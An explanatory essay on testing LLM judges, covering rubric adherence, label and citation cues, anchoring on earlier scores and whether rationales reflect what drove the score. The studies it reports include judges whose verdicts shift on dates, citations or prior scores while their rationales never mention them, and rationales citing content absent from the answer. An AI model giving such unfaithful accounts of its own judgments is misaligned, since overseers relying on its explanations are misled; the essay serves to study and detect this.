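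Judging several criteria in one prompt seems to be less reliable when the text is long. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents' research reports and records of programming sessions met yes-or-no criteria. For the reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one prompt had small and mixed effects. For the programming records, which averaged 49,400 tokens, all six judges became less accurate with four or five criteria per prompt, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five criteria.

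The exact losses are uncertain because this comparison used only a fifth of the data. If the subset was typical, it had only about 30 unmet criteria from programming sessions, and balanced accuracy gives these together as much weight as the many criteria that the agents met. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of finding evidence for several decisions in one long record. A student's answer about spoons is a few dozen words long, so *PRIMEAPE*'s chatbot responses are probably the better guide for classroom marking.

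### Replacing the stated rule with a familiar one

Peng and colleagues also compared the judges' explanations with human reasons to see how the judges had gone wrong. In one case, the criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted this because the user had also written in English. Answering in the user's language is usually good practice, but here it didn't meet the criterion.

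This is a single published case, and the study doesn't report how often such substitutions occur. It does describe two broader types of error, in which judges either accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rejected a report that described a software filter because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

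The strongest judges rarely made such mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the research reports, and GPT-5.4 had 89.4% on the programming sessions. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which the researchers set by rechecking the annotators' disagreements. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different errors, with an average overlap of 16% on the reports and 21% on the programming sessions. The overlap should have been larger if difficult criteria had caused most of the errors.

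A stricter instruction doesn't reliably make the judges more accurate. Telling them to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on programming sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Editing the rubric could show whether a judge substitutes a general norm for the stated rule. The tester would keep the English response and change the rule from "writes in Chinese" to "writes in English". A judge that follows the rubric would reject the response under the first rule and accept it under the second, while a judge that applies the norm would accept it both times.

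The spoon rubric has a similar trap. The teacher's first graded example wrongly calls the metal spoon colder but still earns a 2 for heat flow. A judge that by default withholds full marks from any answer containing a mistake would give a similar answer a 1. The graded example shows that the correct score under this rubric is a 2. But if every other example had the same level on both criteria, the judge could still learn from them that the two scores match.

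### When the rubric doesn't settle the verdict

Testing whether a judge follows its rubric assumes that the rubric requires a particular verdict, but in pairwise judging with several criteria it often doesn't. Suppose one student earns a 1 on both spoon criteria and another earns a 0 for temperature and a 2 for heat flow. The rubric determines both students' scores but not whose answer is better.

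*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *silent value completion* for cases where the rubric doesn't determine a winner but the judge names one anyway, without stating the extra assumption needed to do so. In the paper's example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B recommends just one way and keeps to 12 words. Each response meets two of the four criteria and fails the other two.

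To see what the rubric supports, let *x*ₖ be +1 if A is better on criterion *k*, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. If *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion, A's lead is

$$u = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

A leads by 0.40 when each of its criteria has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's has a weight of 0.15, and B leads by the same margin when the weights are swapped. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it supports neither A nor B as the winner. It would support A only if A led under every set of weights it allows.

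The researchers then built a benchmark in which the prompt stated which response was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to assess any text. The prompt told the judge to name a winner only if that response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly told it not to count criteria. Six open models, run without hidden reasoning, judged every pair correctly when the criteria didn't conflict. But on the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases.

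Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses to check whether these choices reflected a preference for a response or for its position. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same response after the swap, and all of them favoured the response that was better on more criteria. Most of the other choices depended on the order. Mistral Small, for instance, named a winner only when the response that was better on more criteria came first.

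Reasoning removed nearly all these errors. Three models with reasoning on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 decisions on conflicting pairs. The errors in the simpler set-up therefore came from misapplying the rule, and current reasoning judges may avoid them when the prompt supplies both the rule and the result for each criterion.

However, reasoning can't settle how to trade off criteria when the rubric doesn't specify it. When judges had to read the responses themselves and the rubric left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol didn't state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Even with the explicit rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations of chatbot responses for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. It may have assessed the criteria differently from the raters and seen no conflict, so those 16 verdicts didn't necessarily break the rule.

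The teacher could avoid the problem by keeping the two spoon scores separate or by stating how much each criterion counts. Graded comparisons might also solve it. If the student who understood heat flow won every comparison, the judge could infer that this criterion matters more. But the judge could also learn from the same examples to prefer the longer answer, and if the rubric didn't state the trade-off, we couldn't tell from the verdict alone which it had learned.

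## Changing superficial cues to see whether the score moves and the rationale says so

A tester can also keep the rubric fixed and change a feature that the rubric gives no weight. The result is a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of an input that differ in one chosen feature. A judge that follows the rubric should give both versions the same score, apart from the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. If the score changes by more than that, the tester can check whether the rationale mentions the feature.

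Some features, such as source, date or author, are labels attached to a text. The teacher could write "A physics teacher gave this answer" below the 25-word spoon answer without changing its wording. Length, tone, grammar and citations are part of the text itself, so they are harder to change without also changing the physics.

Nearly all the judges in these experiments were zero-shot, so most of the findings apply to few-shot judges only by inference. The exceptions are some judges of student essays and one judge of technical documents.

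### Swapping dates and authors

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better of two texts. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with long explanatory answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt ended with an invented label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

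GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950. This 30-point difference is the study's *verdict shift rate*, which was 16 points for Gemini. With source labels, GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert over those from an unknown source by 18 points on ELI5, and Gemini favoured those labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's by 22 points on the stories.

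The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that mention the label. It was zero for both judges and every label. The rationales discussed qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Its title overstates the findings, because two of the judges often mentioned some of the labels. Here are six contrasting results.

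| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift in points | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Black or white | −3 | 46% |

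The dates shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen3's verdicts about equally, but only Qwen3's rationales mentioned them. On the stories, the dates shifted Qwen3's verdicts nearly as much, but its rationales hardly ever mentioned them. Rationales often mentioned the ethnicity labels, but these labels barely shifted the verdicts. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label affects its verdicts.

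The prompt may partly explain why the rationales don't mention the superficial cue. It required the verdict first and then a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. That wording encourages a remark about quality, and a one-sentence answer leaves little room for anything else. But many judging prompts are worded this way, so their users would get rationales with the same omission.

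The judges are also old models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and developers have since released successors to all six models in the later study. Experiments with 2026 models have found strong effects of citations and status records, but these are different cues and don't show whether a current judge would still favour a 2025 label. GPT-4o's results for dates are identical in the two studies, which suggests that they come from the same runs and aren't independent evidence.

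### Changed verdicts and net shifts

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. Their tables report a different quantity. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge chose whichever text had the 2025 label, both times, and *b* the share in which it chose whichever text had the 1950 label. Then

$$\text{share of changed verdicts} = a + b, \qquad \text{net shift} = a - b$$

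The values in the tables are net shifts, not shares of changed verdicts, since some are negative. For GPT-4o on ELI5, *a* − *b* is 0.30, but the published selection rates (72% and 42%) are compatible with any *b* from 0 to 0.28, so the share of verdicts that changed could be anywhere from 30% to 86%.

The net shift is a sensible measure of a consistent preference because random changes tend to cancel, but it can also hide effects in opposite directions. Qwen3's −3 for ethnicity could mean that only three verdicts changed, or that the judge followed the label "Black" in 20 pairs and "white" in 23. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively neutral about ethnicity, but the net shift shows only that they had no consistent preference.

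A tester should report both quantities, along with the repeat-run baseline. Neither paper gives a baseline or confidence intervals. With 100 pairs, the smaller shifts of 4 to 7 points depend on a few verdicts.

The acknowledgment rate has a similar weakness, because it covers all the rationales, not just those for changed verdicts. Qwen3 wrote 200 rationales for the ELI5 dates, two for each pair, and 114 of them mentioned a date. If exactly 32 pairs had changed verdicts, the other 68 pairs would account for 136 rationales, enough to contain all 114 mentions. The 57% rate is therefore equally compatible with Qwen3 never mentioning the date when the verdict changed and with Qwen3 always mentioning it then. GPT-4o's rate of zero is unambiguous, because it means that none of its rationales mentioned the date, whether or not the verdict changed. A more informative rate would count only the pairs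 in which the verdict followed the label.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured how an earlier score, which is also a label, affected eight judges. Each judge scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving the attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

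The note lowered the scores given by seven of the eight judges. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. The attempt number may have contributed, since the study didn't test the previous score alone.

In a closer test on one creative-writing text, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero. It fell about as far when the previous score it saw was 3.9 as when it was 1.0, so GPT-4.1 wasn't simply moving its score towards that number. It may have been responding to the implication that the text had already failed once.

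The researchers also tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the note. These are its average scores for one summary:

| Prompt | Without the note | With the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With the warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the scores by about as much when there was no note to disregard as when there was one. A developer who looked only at the prompts with the note would see the score rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and wrongly conclude that the warning had reversed half of the note's effect.

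The same warning did help on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. Without the warning, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. The judges in the scoring experiment also wrote rationales, but the study doesn't report how often these mentioned the earlier score.

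### Editing what an essay rubric rewards

Label tests don't show whether the score also responds to the rubric's criteria. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) tested this with essays by English learners. They identified three criteria that the rubrics of the major English tests share: correct language, complex language and good organization. They used GPT-4 Turbo and simple programs to make eight edited versions of each essay.

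The table shows how four of the edits changed the average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for one collection. BERT is an older and much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 9,900 scored essays. The other two judges were zero-shot.

| | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all the errors | +1.03 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell some of the words | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
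| Use more complex words and sentences | +0.42 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Shuffle all the sentences | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| *Weighted kappa with human scores* | *0.74* | *0.38* | *0.39* |

BERT's scores agreed with human scores far better than the two LLM judges' scores did, but shuffling an essay's sentences barely changed BERT's scores. A school that chose a judge by kappa alone would pick one whose scores hardly depend on how an essay is organized.

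The test checks the direction of each score change but not its size. Llama's scores rose almost twice as much when the vocabulary was inflated as when every error was corrected. Wang and colleagues count any rise as a sign that the judge follows the rubric, but a judge that overrates long words would also raise the score. The vocabulary edit also changed meaning as well as style. In one example, it changed "shoes" to "footwear", as intended, but it also changed the student's "store" to a "boutique", which is a different kind of shop.

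Some of the judges were few-shot. On a second collection, written by school students, graded examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's kappa from 0.26 to 0.47, and the few-shot version still responded to all eight edits in the expected direction. But examples lowered Llama 3 8B's kappa from 0.35 to 0.05.

The researchers then asked the few-shot GPT-4 Turbo for feedback on the essays it had scored. Three annotators, who saw neither version of an essay, compared the feedback on the original and edited versions and tried to detect the edit. They detected inflated vocabulary in every case, corrected errors in 72% of cases, and the shuffling of all the sentences in only 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that shuffling was hard to detect because the original essays were already loosely organized, so both versions received similar advice about organization.

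The feedback clearly depends on the essay, but it may not explain the score. The prompt asked for comments on organization, language use and conventions, so the model would have commented on all three even if its score had depended on only one.

Whether an edit tests a criterion or a superficial cue depends on the rubric. An essay rubric might reward the vocabulary in "The metallic utensil extracts thermal energy from the hand more rapidly than its wooden counterpart." On criterion B, that sentence earns the same 2 as "metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood", and "Metal is an intrinsically frigid substance" earns a 0 despite its formal vocabulary.

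### Adding citations to the same answer

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested three newer judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They took 200 answers to questions that require combining several facts and made a second version of each, adding a block of citations that only repeated evidence already in the answer. Since the two versions had the same substance, the correct verdict was a tie.

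When prompted only to pick the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. They almost never chose the uncited version, so nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

To find the cause, the researchers added parts of the citation block separately. GPT-5.5 preferred the longer version 58.8% of the time when they added only source titles, and never when they added only evidence text without naming a source. When they added plain padding, it preferred the unpadded version 99.5% of the time. The judge was apparently responding to signs of a source, not to length.

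The preference can distort a ranking of systems. In another test, the judges compared four versions of the answers to 200 questions: a bare answer, a full answer, the same full answer with citations, and a partial answer with citations. Every version met every other in both orders and got one point for a win and half a point for a tie. These are GPT-5.5's results for the two full versions, as percentages of the maximum score:

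| Judging procedure | Full answer, uncited | Full answer, cited |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 66.62 | 98.17 |
| TRACE | 83.00 | 83.17 |

The gap comes from direct comparisons between these two versions. With the simple prompt, the cited version won 371 of 400 comparisons and tied the other 29. With TRACE, all 400 were ties. A version that always tied with the other and always beat the two weaker versions would score 83.3, so the TRACE scores are almost exactly what equal treatment would produce.

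TRACE uses two model calls. The first converts both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts and missing support, and leaves out the citations. The second compares the records. Zhao and colleagues report that this costs more than five times as much as a single call. They also point out that the first call may already do some of the judging when it identifies missing support.

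An easier remedy is to instruct the judge to put correctness first and give citations no credit by themselves. This produced 398 ties out of 400 with GPT-5.5, but it had a side effect on other judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the cited one left out a reasoning step. Both annotators preferred the uncited answer in 91 pairs. Claude chose the uncited answer every time with the simple prompt, but only 71.5% of the time with the stricter one. It called the rest ties, although the stricter prompt included an instruction to separate equally correct answers by how complete their support was. GPT-5.5 still chose correctly 99% of the time.

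### Noticing a cue and using it

Whenever the judges preferred the cited version of an answer, their rationales contained words about sources or citations. But such words also appeared in rationales for ties: 96.5% of GPT-5.5's, 40.1% of Claude's and 15.6% of DeepSeek's. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish *cue perception* from *cue use*, since a judge can notice and mention a citation without giving it any weight.

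The rationale alone can't separate the two, but a counterfactual pair can, because it shows whether the verdict changes:

| | The score follows the cue | The score does not follow the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **The rationale mentions the cue** | Used and reported | Noticed but apparently not used |
| **The rationale does not mention it** | Used but not reported | No sign of the cue |

GPT-4o's verdicts on dated answers belong in the bottom left cell. GPT-5.5's ties belong in the top right.

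Some rationales are hard to classify because they describe the cue as a quality of the answer. When the judges preferred a cited version, they often described it as better supported, more verifiable or more traceable. Suppose a student adds "(Source: our physics textbook, page 41)" to a spoon answer that deserves a 1. The judge raises the score to 2 and writes, "The explanation is well supported, so 2." Searching the rationale for "textbook" would find nothing, and a reader would think the judge had assessed the explanation.

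The teacher could see that this rationale departs from the rubric, because criterion B doesn't mention support. If the rubric did ask for "a well-supported explanation", the same sentence would look like a correct application. The tester would then have to check what support one version has that the other lacks. The textbook reference adds no observation or reasoning step, so only the reference itself can explain the higher score.

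The description "more traceable" may still be true, since a reader can look up a cited source. But the judge is wrong to give weight to traceability, which isn't in the rubric.

### When a cue is evidence

A defender of the judges could object that these cues often carry information. Someone who can't check an answer about medicine has good reason to prefer a recent one by an expert. The labels in the ELI5 experiment were invented, but the judges could not detect this. The prompt included correctness among the things to consider, and a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. The objection is weaker for the short stories, because a story doesn't get worse with age.

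For some questions, the date determines the right answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check answers about which document specifies an internet standard on a given date. In 48 cases, the answer cited a document that a newer one had already replaced. Each case had a control with the same answer, but the question gave an earlier date, when the old document was still valid. A judge that ignored dates would give both answers the same verdict and so get one wrong.

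In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also wrongly rejected 43 of the 48 controls. It was rejecting citations of old documents regardless of the date in the question. Adding two worked examples, one of which showed a correct answer being accepted, cut the wrong rejections to 5 without reducing the number of outdated citations caught. This is a rare direct test of a few-shot judge, and the examples taught the judge when a cue matters, but the pilot involved only one model and one pair of examples.

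The main experiment gave the judges another legitimate piece of evidence, a line from a record showing which documents had been replaced. The complete record helped. GPT-5.5 caught all 48 outdated citations and stopped rejecting older documents that a newer one had merely updated. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The judges could still see the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations the judges caught.

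| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The record made every judge miss citations it had caught from the documents alone, even when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. The warning worked much better than the one about earlier scores, at least for three judges. Shah and colleagues point out that their warning described a specific, real defect and that the judges had the contradicting documents in front of them. But with the warning, GPT-5.5 again rejected eight of the 48 documents that were still valid, the same number as without a record. It seems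 to have gone back to relying on the documents without weighing them against the record.

The output format partly explains why the judges did not mention conflicts between the record and the documents, because it had no place to report them. When the researchers added one, Gemini reported a conflict in 14 of the 24 cases, Gemma in three, GPT-5.5 in two and Claude in none. A low acknowledgment rate can therefore mean that a judge detected a problem but had no place to report it, though this explains little of why the other three models did not report conflicts.

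A cue can help predict a score without being relevant under the rubric. For example, a student's last mark helps predict the next one. A judge that used it might agree more closely with the teacher, but it would be marking the student's record instead of the answer. To decide whether a cue is relevant, the teacher can imagine two word-for-word identical answers that differ only in the cue. The cue is superficial if the rubric requires the same score for both, and relevant otherwise.

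The date is evidence when a judge grades the citation of an internet standard, because the citation can be right on one date and wrong on another. But the levels of criterion B depend only on the answer's statements about heat, so the same words should earn the same score whether they were written in 1950 or 2025, by a pupil or a professor, and after a good mark or a bad one.

To see whether length or citations affect the score, the teacher has to compare answers that say the same thing about heat. A longer answer often earns a higher score because it includes the comparison between metal and wood. If the extra words only describe the kitchen, the score should stay the same. A citation is relevant if the rubric asks students to cite sources for their claims, but a careful marker would still check that the source supports the claim.

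Some of the score shifts may be justified because old explanations are more often wrong, but if that was why GPT-4o preferred the 2025 answers, it could have said so in its rationales. A teacher who read "Response 1 dates from 1950 and may be outdated" could check whether the science had changed. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its rationales, so readers had no reason to check.

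## Testing whether the rationale accounts for the score

A tester who swaps dates or adds citations has to guess which cue might affect the score. Other tests start from the rationale. The weakest only check that it fits the score, and the strongest measure whether the factors it mentions are the ones that change the score.

### Whether the rationale supports the score

The simplest test is whether the rationale is consistent with the score. For example, "The answer does not compare metal with wood, so 2" fails because a 2 on criterion B requires that comparison.

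*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* automated this check. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, evaluated answers to medical and scientific questions against yes-or-no criteria. Their standard prompt contained a few worked examples with explanations. These examples were the same for every question and mostly showed how to handle criteria that describe a fault.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then audited the judge's explanations. It received the answer, criterion, explanation and verdict, and checked whether the explanation supported the verdict. An explanation for a "true" verdict had to support every required part of the criterion, while one for a "false" verdict only had to identify one part that was missing, contradicted or insufficient. Explanations that were too vague to justify the verdict failed.

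The researchers also had the judges score each criterion from 0 to 10. For these scores, the auditor decided whether the number reasonably summarized the explanation, allowing for small differences. The study covered eight settings, combining the two judges with two answering models and two subjects. In seven of them, true-or-false verdicts were more consistent with their explanations than the 0–10 scores were. But the audit applied a different rule to each format, and true-or-false verdicts may have passed more easily because one fault is enough to justify a "false", whereas a 4 has to match how serious the fault sounds.

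In seven of the eight settings, explanations were more consistent when the judge gave its verdict first. A judge can fit its explanation to a verdict it has already given, so high consistency is poor evidence that the explanation determined the verdict.

A rationale can also pass this test by citing an explanation that isn't in the answer. For instance, Deng and colleagues' judge credited the one-word answer "solution" with an explanation that fully supported the mark. The hidden-length judge could likewise give a 2 to the 91-word answer about cold metal and write, "The answer says that metal takes heat from the hand faster than wood, so 2." This rationale agrees with the score even though the answer doesn't say that.

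The auditor in the study also had the answer, so it could have detected such an invention. However, it was instructed to check whether the explanation supported the verdict, not whether the explanation was true.

Passing this test shows only that the score and the rationale don't contradict each other. A failure is more informative, because it means at least one of them is wrong.

### Explanations that are consistent but false

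Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether models' explanations were true separately from whether they were consistent with the models' answers. Every example in their prompts had an explanation, so the models also explained their answers to new questions. In one task, the prompt listed invented facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asked who hangs out with a student. A program checked whether the explanation used facts from the list and whether it led to the model's answer.

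The table shows the percentage of explanations that were consistent with the answer and the percentage that were true to the list.

| Model | Explanation first: consistent | Explanation first: true | Answer first: consistent | Answer first: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 47 | 77 | 81 | 64 |
| GPT-3 | 65 | 59 | 83 | 52 |
| InstructGPT | 65 | 73 | 95 | 52 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85 | 92 | 96 | 83 |

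All four models gave more consistent but less truthful explanations when they answered first. InstructGPT's explanations fitted its answers 95% of the time, but nearly half misstated the facts. On questions about longer passages, however, its explanations were both more consistent and more often true when they came before the answer. These models are several years old, and the newest, text-davinci-002, already made far fewer false statements than the others.

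False explanations still helped identify wrong answers. When InstructGPT answered before explaining, its answer and explanation were either both right or both wrong in 90% of cases. Ye and Durrett took the first of the model's five most probable answers that had a true explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

A teacher can do something similar by checking that the answer contains everything the rationale attributes to the student. This would catch the invented comparison in the 91-word answer, but not a judge that scores by length but justifies the score by quoting a real comparison from a long answer.

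### Whether an expert gives the same reason

Another approach is to compare the judge's reason with an expert's. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. The judges decided whether each answer left out information that a patient needed. Some were zero-shot, while others had three or ten examples annotated by clinicians. Bagaria and colleagues cite the study when they recommend auditing judges' rationales.

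In 8,725 cases, the judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete. GPT-5 Mini then compared their reasons:

| Overlap between the reasons | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same core concern | 24.6% |
| Partial overlap | 45.2% |
| Entirely different concerns | 30.2% |

In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead called for advice on when to stop exercising and a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. The comparison was lenient toward the judges, because naming the clinician's concern among many others still counted as a match.

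The figures have some weaknesses. GPT-5 Mini, which made the comparisons, was also one of the three models under test, and the researchers guided it with only a few hand-labelled examples. For the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 decided whether an answer met the clinicians' criteria, so the "clinician" verdict came partly from a model.

The few-shot judges flagged far more answers as incomplete. On the larger dataset with a three-point rubric, Llama 3.3 70B found 4% of the incomplete answers without examples and 47% with them. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that the judges became stricter without getting better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The evidence is mixed. The AUC, their measure of this ability (0.5 is guessing), rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in five. For Llama in the comparison above, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63. No few-shot judge exceeded 0.64.

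Few-shot prompting also changed the judges' explanations. When judges using the three-point rubric passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, 77.0% of the zero-shot explanations did not mention the clinicians' concern, compared with 49.9% of the few-shot ones. But the few-shot explanations more often mentioned the omission and described it as unimportant. The graded examples may not have caused any of these differences, because the few-shot prompts also included instructions to look for missing information and to structure the explanation in four steps.

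The study tests whether judges and clinicians give the same reasons, not whether the judges' rationales are faithful. A medical answer can leave out several things, so a judge may accurately report the omission that led to its verdict while the clinician names another. Agreement on reasons still matters if someone acts on them. A program that revised the pregnancy answer on the judge's advice would add a list of conditions and leave out the warning about falling weights.

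### Predicting the score of an edited answer

If a rationale reports what determined the score, it should help a reader predict how the judge will score a slightly different answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. They don't ask readers to predict the original score because the explanation often gives it away with a phrase like "so 2".

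In their method, a language model writes several edited inputs that the explanation seems to cover. A reader sees the original input, output and explanation, and infers the output for each edited input. The researchers discard any input for which the explanation implies no particular output. They then calculate

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

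Here *C* is the set of remaining edited inputs, *h*(*x*′) is the output the reader expects, and *o*(*x*′) is the model's actual output. The term in brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

One of the teacher's four examples is an 88-word answer that compares metal with wood and describes trying both spoons at home. Suppose it were a new answer, and the hidden-length judge gave it a 2 with the rationale "it compares how fast heat leaves the hand". A reader who believed this rationale would make the following predictions.

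| Edit to the answer | Score the reader expects | Score the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Change "spoon" to "fork" throughout | 2 | 2 |
| Cut the account of the experiment at home, leaving 20 words | 2 | 0 |
| Replace everything about heat with remarks about cold metal, keeping the length | 0 | 2 |

The reader is right once in three tries, for a precision of 33%. If the tester had made only noun swaps, the precision would have been 100%. The result depends heavily on whether the edits separate the stated reason from other possible causes.

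Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions and on a task close to pairwise judging, in which the model had to pick the response to an online post that people would prefer. The prompt had no scoring rubric. Precision was between 85% and 93% on the judging task and between 77% and 84% on the yes-or-no questions. The models' choices on the judging task were therefore fairly predictable, even though they matched people's preferences only 66.7% of the time on average.

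Precision was about the same whether the explanation came before or after the choice. For GPT-4 on the judging task, it was 93.0% with the explanation first and 91.5% with the choice first. The test can therefore be informative about rationales that the judge writes after its score.

As a check on the method, the researchers had the models explain the answer they had *not* chosen. Precision on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least detect explanations that support an answer the model didn't choose. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02).

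The high precision on the judging task is harder to interpret. GPT-4 made the predictions, partly because people agreed so little about what an explanation implied (kappa = 0.265). GPT-4 was sometimes predicting its own choices and might have guessed many of them without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this problem with a two-phase experiment that tests whether people and language models predict better after seeing the explanation. The LLM judges in that study make the predictions and are not the models whose explanations are being tested.

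The judge can also make the prediction itself. The teacher could ask it what change would lower a particular answer from 2 to 1, make that change and submit the new answer in a fresh prompt to see whether the score drops. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used checks of this kind on several types of explanation. They found that faithfulness varied with the explanation type, model and task, and concluded that such explanations shouldn't be trusted in general.

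A rationale that passes lets readers correctly predict how the edits in the test affect the score, but it may not report what caused the score. For example, a judge that scores by length but cites the comparison in its rationale would pass if every edited answer that kept the comparison was also long.

### Changing the reasoning before the score

When a judge writes its rationale before its score, a tester can alter the rationale and let the judge continue from there. Suppose the judge has written this about the 25-word answer that earns a 2: "It says that heat leaves the hand faster into metal than into wood, so the score is". The tester can make four changes.

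| Change | Text before the score | If the score depends on the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten | "The score is" | It may change |
| Replace with filler | "... so the score is" | It may change |
| Add a mistake | "It does not compare metal with wood, so the score is" | It falls to 1 |
| Reword | "It says that metal draws heat from the hand more quickly than wood does, so the score is" | It stays at 2 |

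*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied tests like these to models answering questions. The answers depended on the written reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others, and most in AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). One explanation in the paper is that the models couldn't solve these problems as well without writing out the steps. If judges behave similarly, a strong judge's score may depend on its rationale only in difficult cases, and not when an answer is clearly a 2.

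Later studies adapted the tests to single answers. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces the later steps of the reasoning with filler, starting from a different step each time, and classifies the replaced steps as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole reasoning with three dots and classifies the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer doesn't change.

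A score that stays the same when the rationale is removed or altered doesn't show that the rationale is unfaithful. A teacher who explains her mark accurately would still give the same mark if somebody crossed out her notes, and a judge may also reach the same score for the same reason without the text. If the tester adds a mistake to the rationale and the score doesn't change, the judge may have reread the student's answer and ignored the mistake, as it should.

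Passing the test shows that the rationale affects the score, but not that it reports what led to the score. For example, a judge might write "compares metal with wood" about every answer over 50 words and then score according to what it has written. Changing the rationale changes the score, so this judge passes. But the answer's length determines the rationale, and the rationale doesn't mention length.

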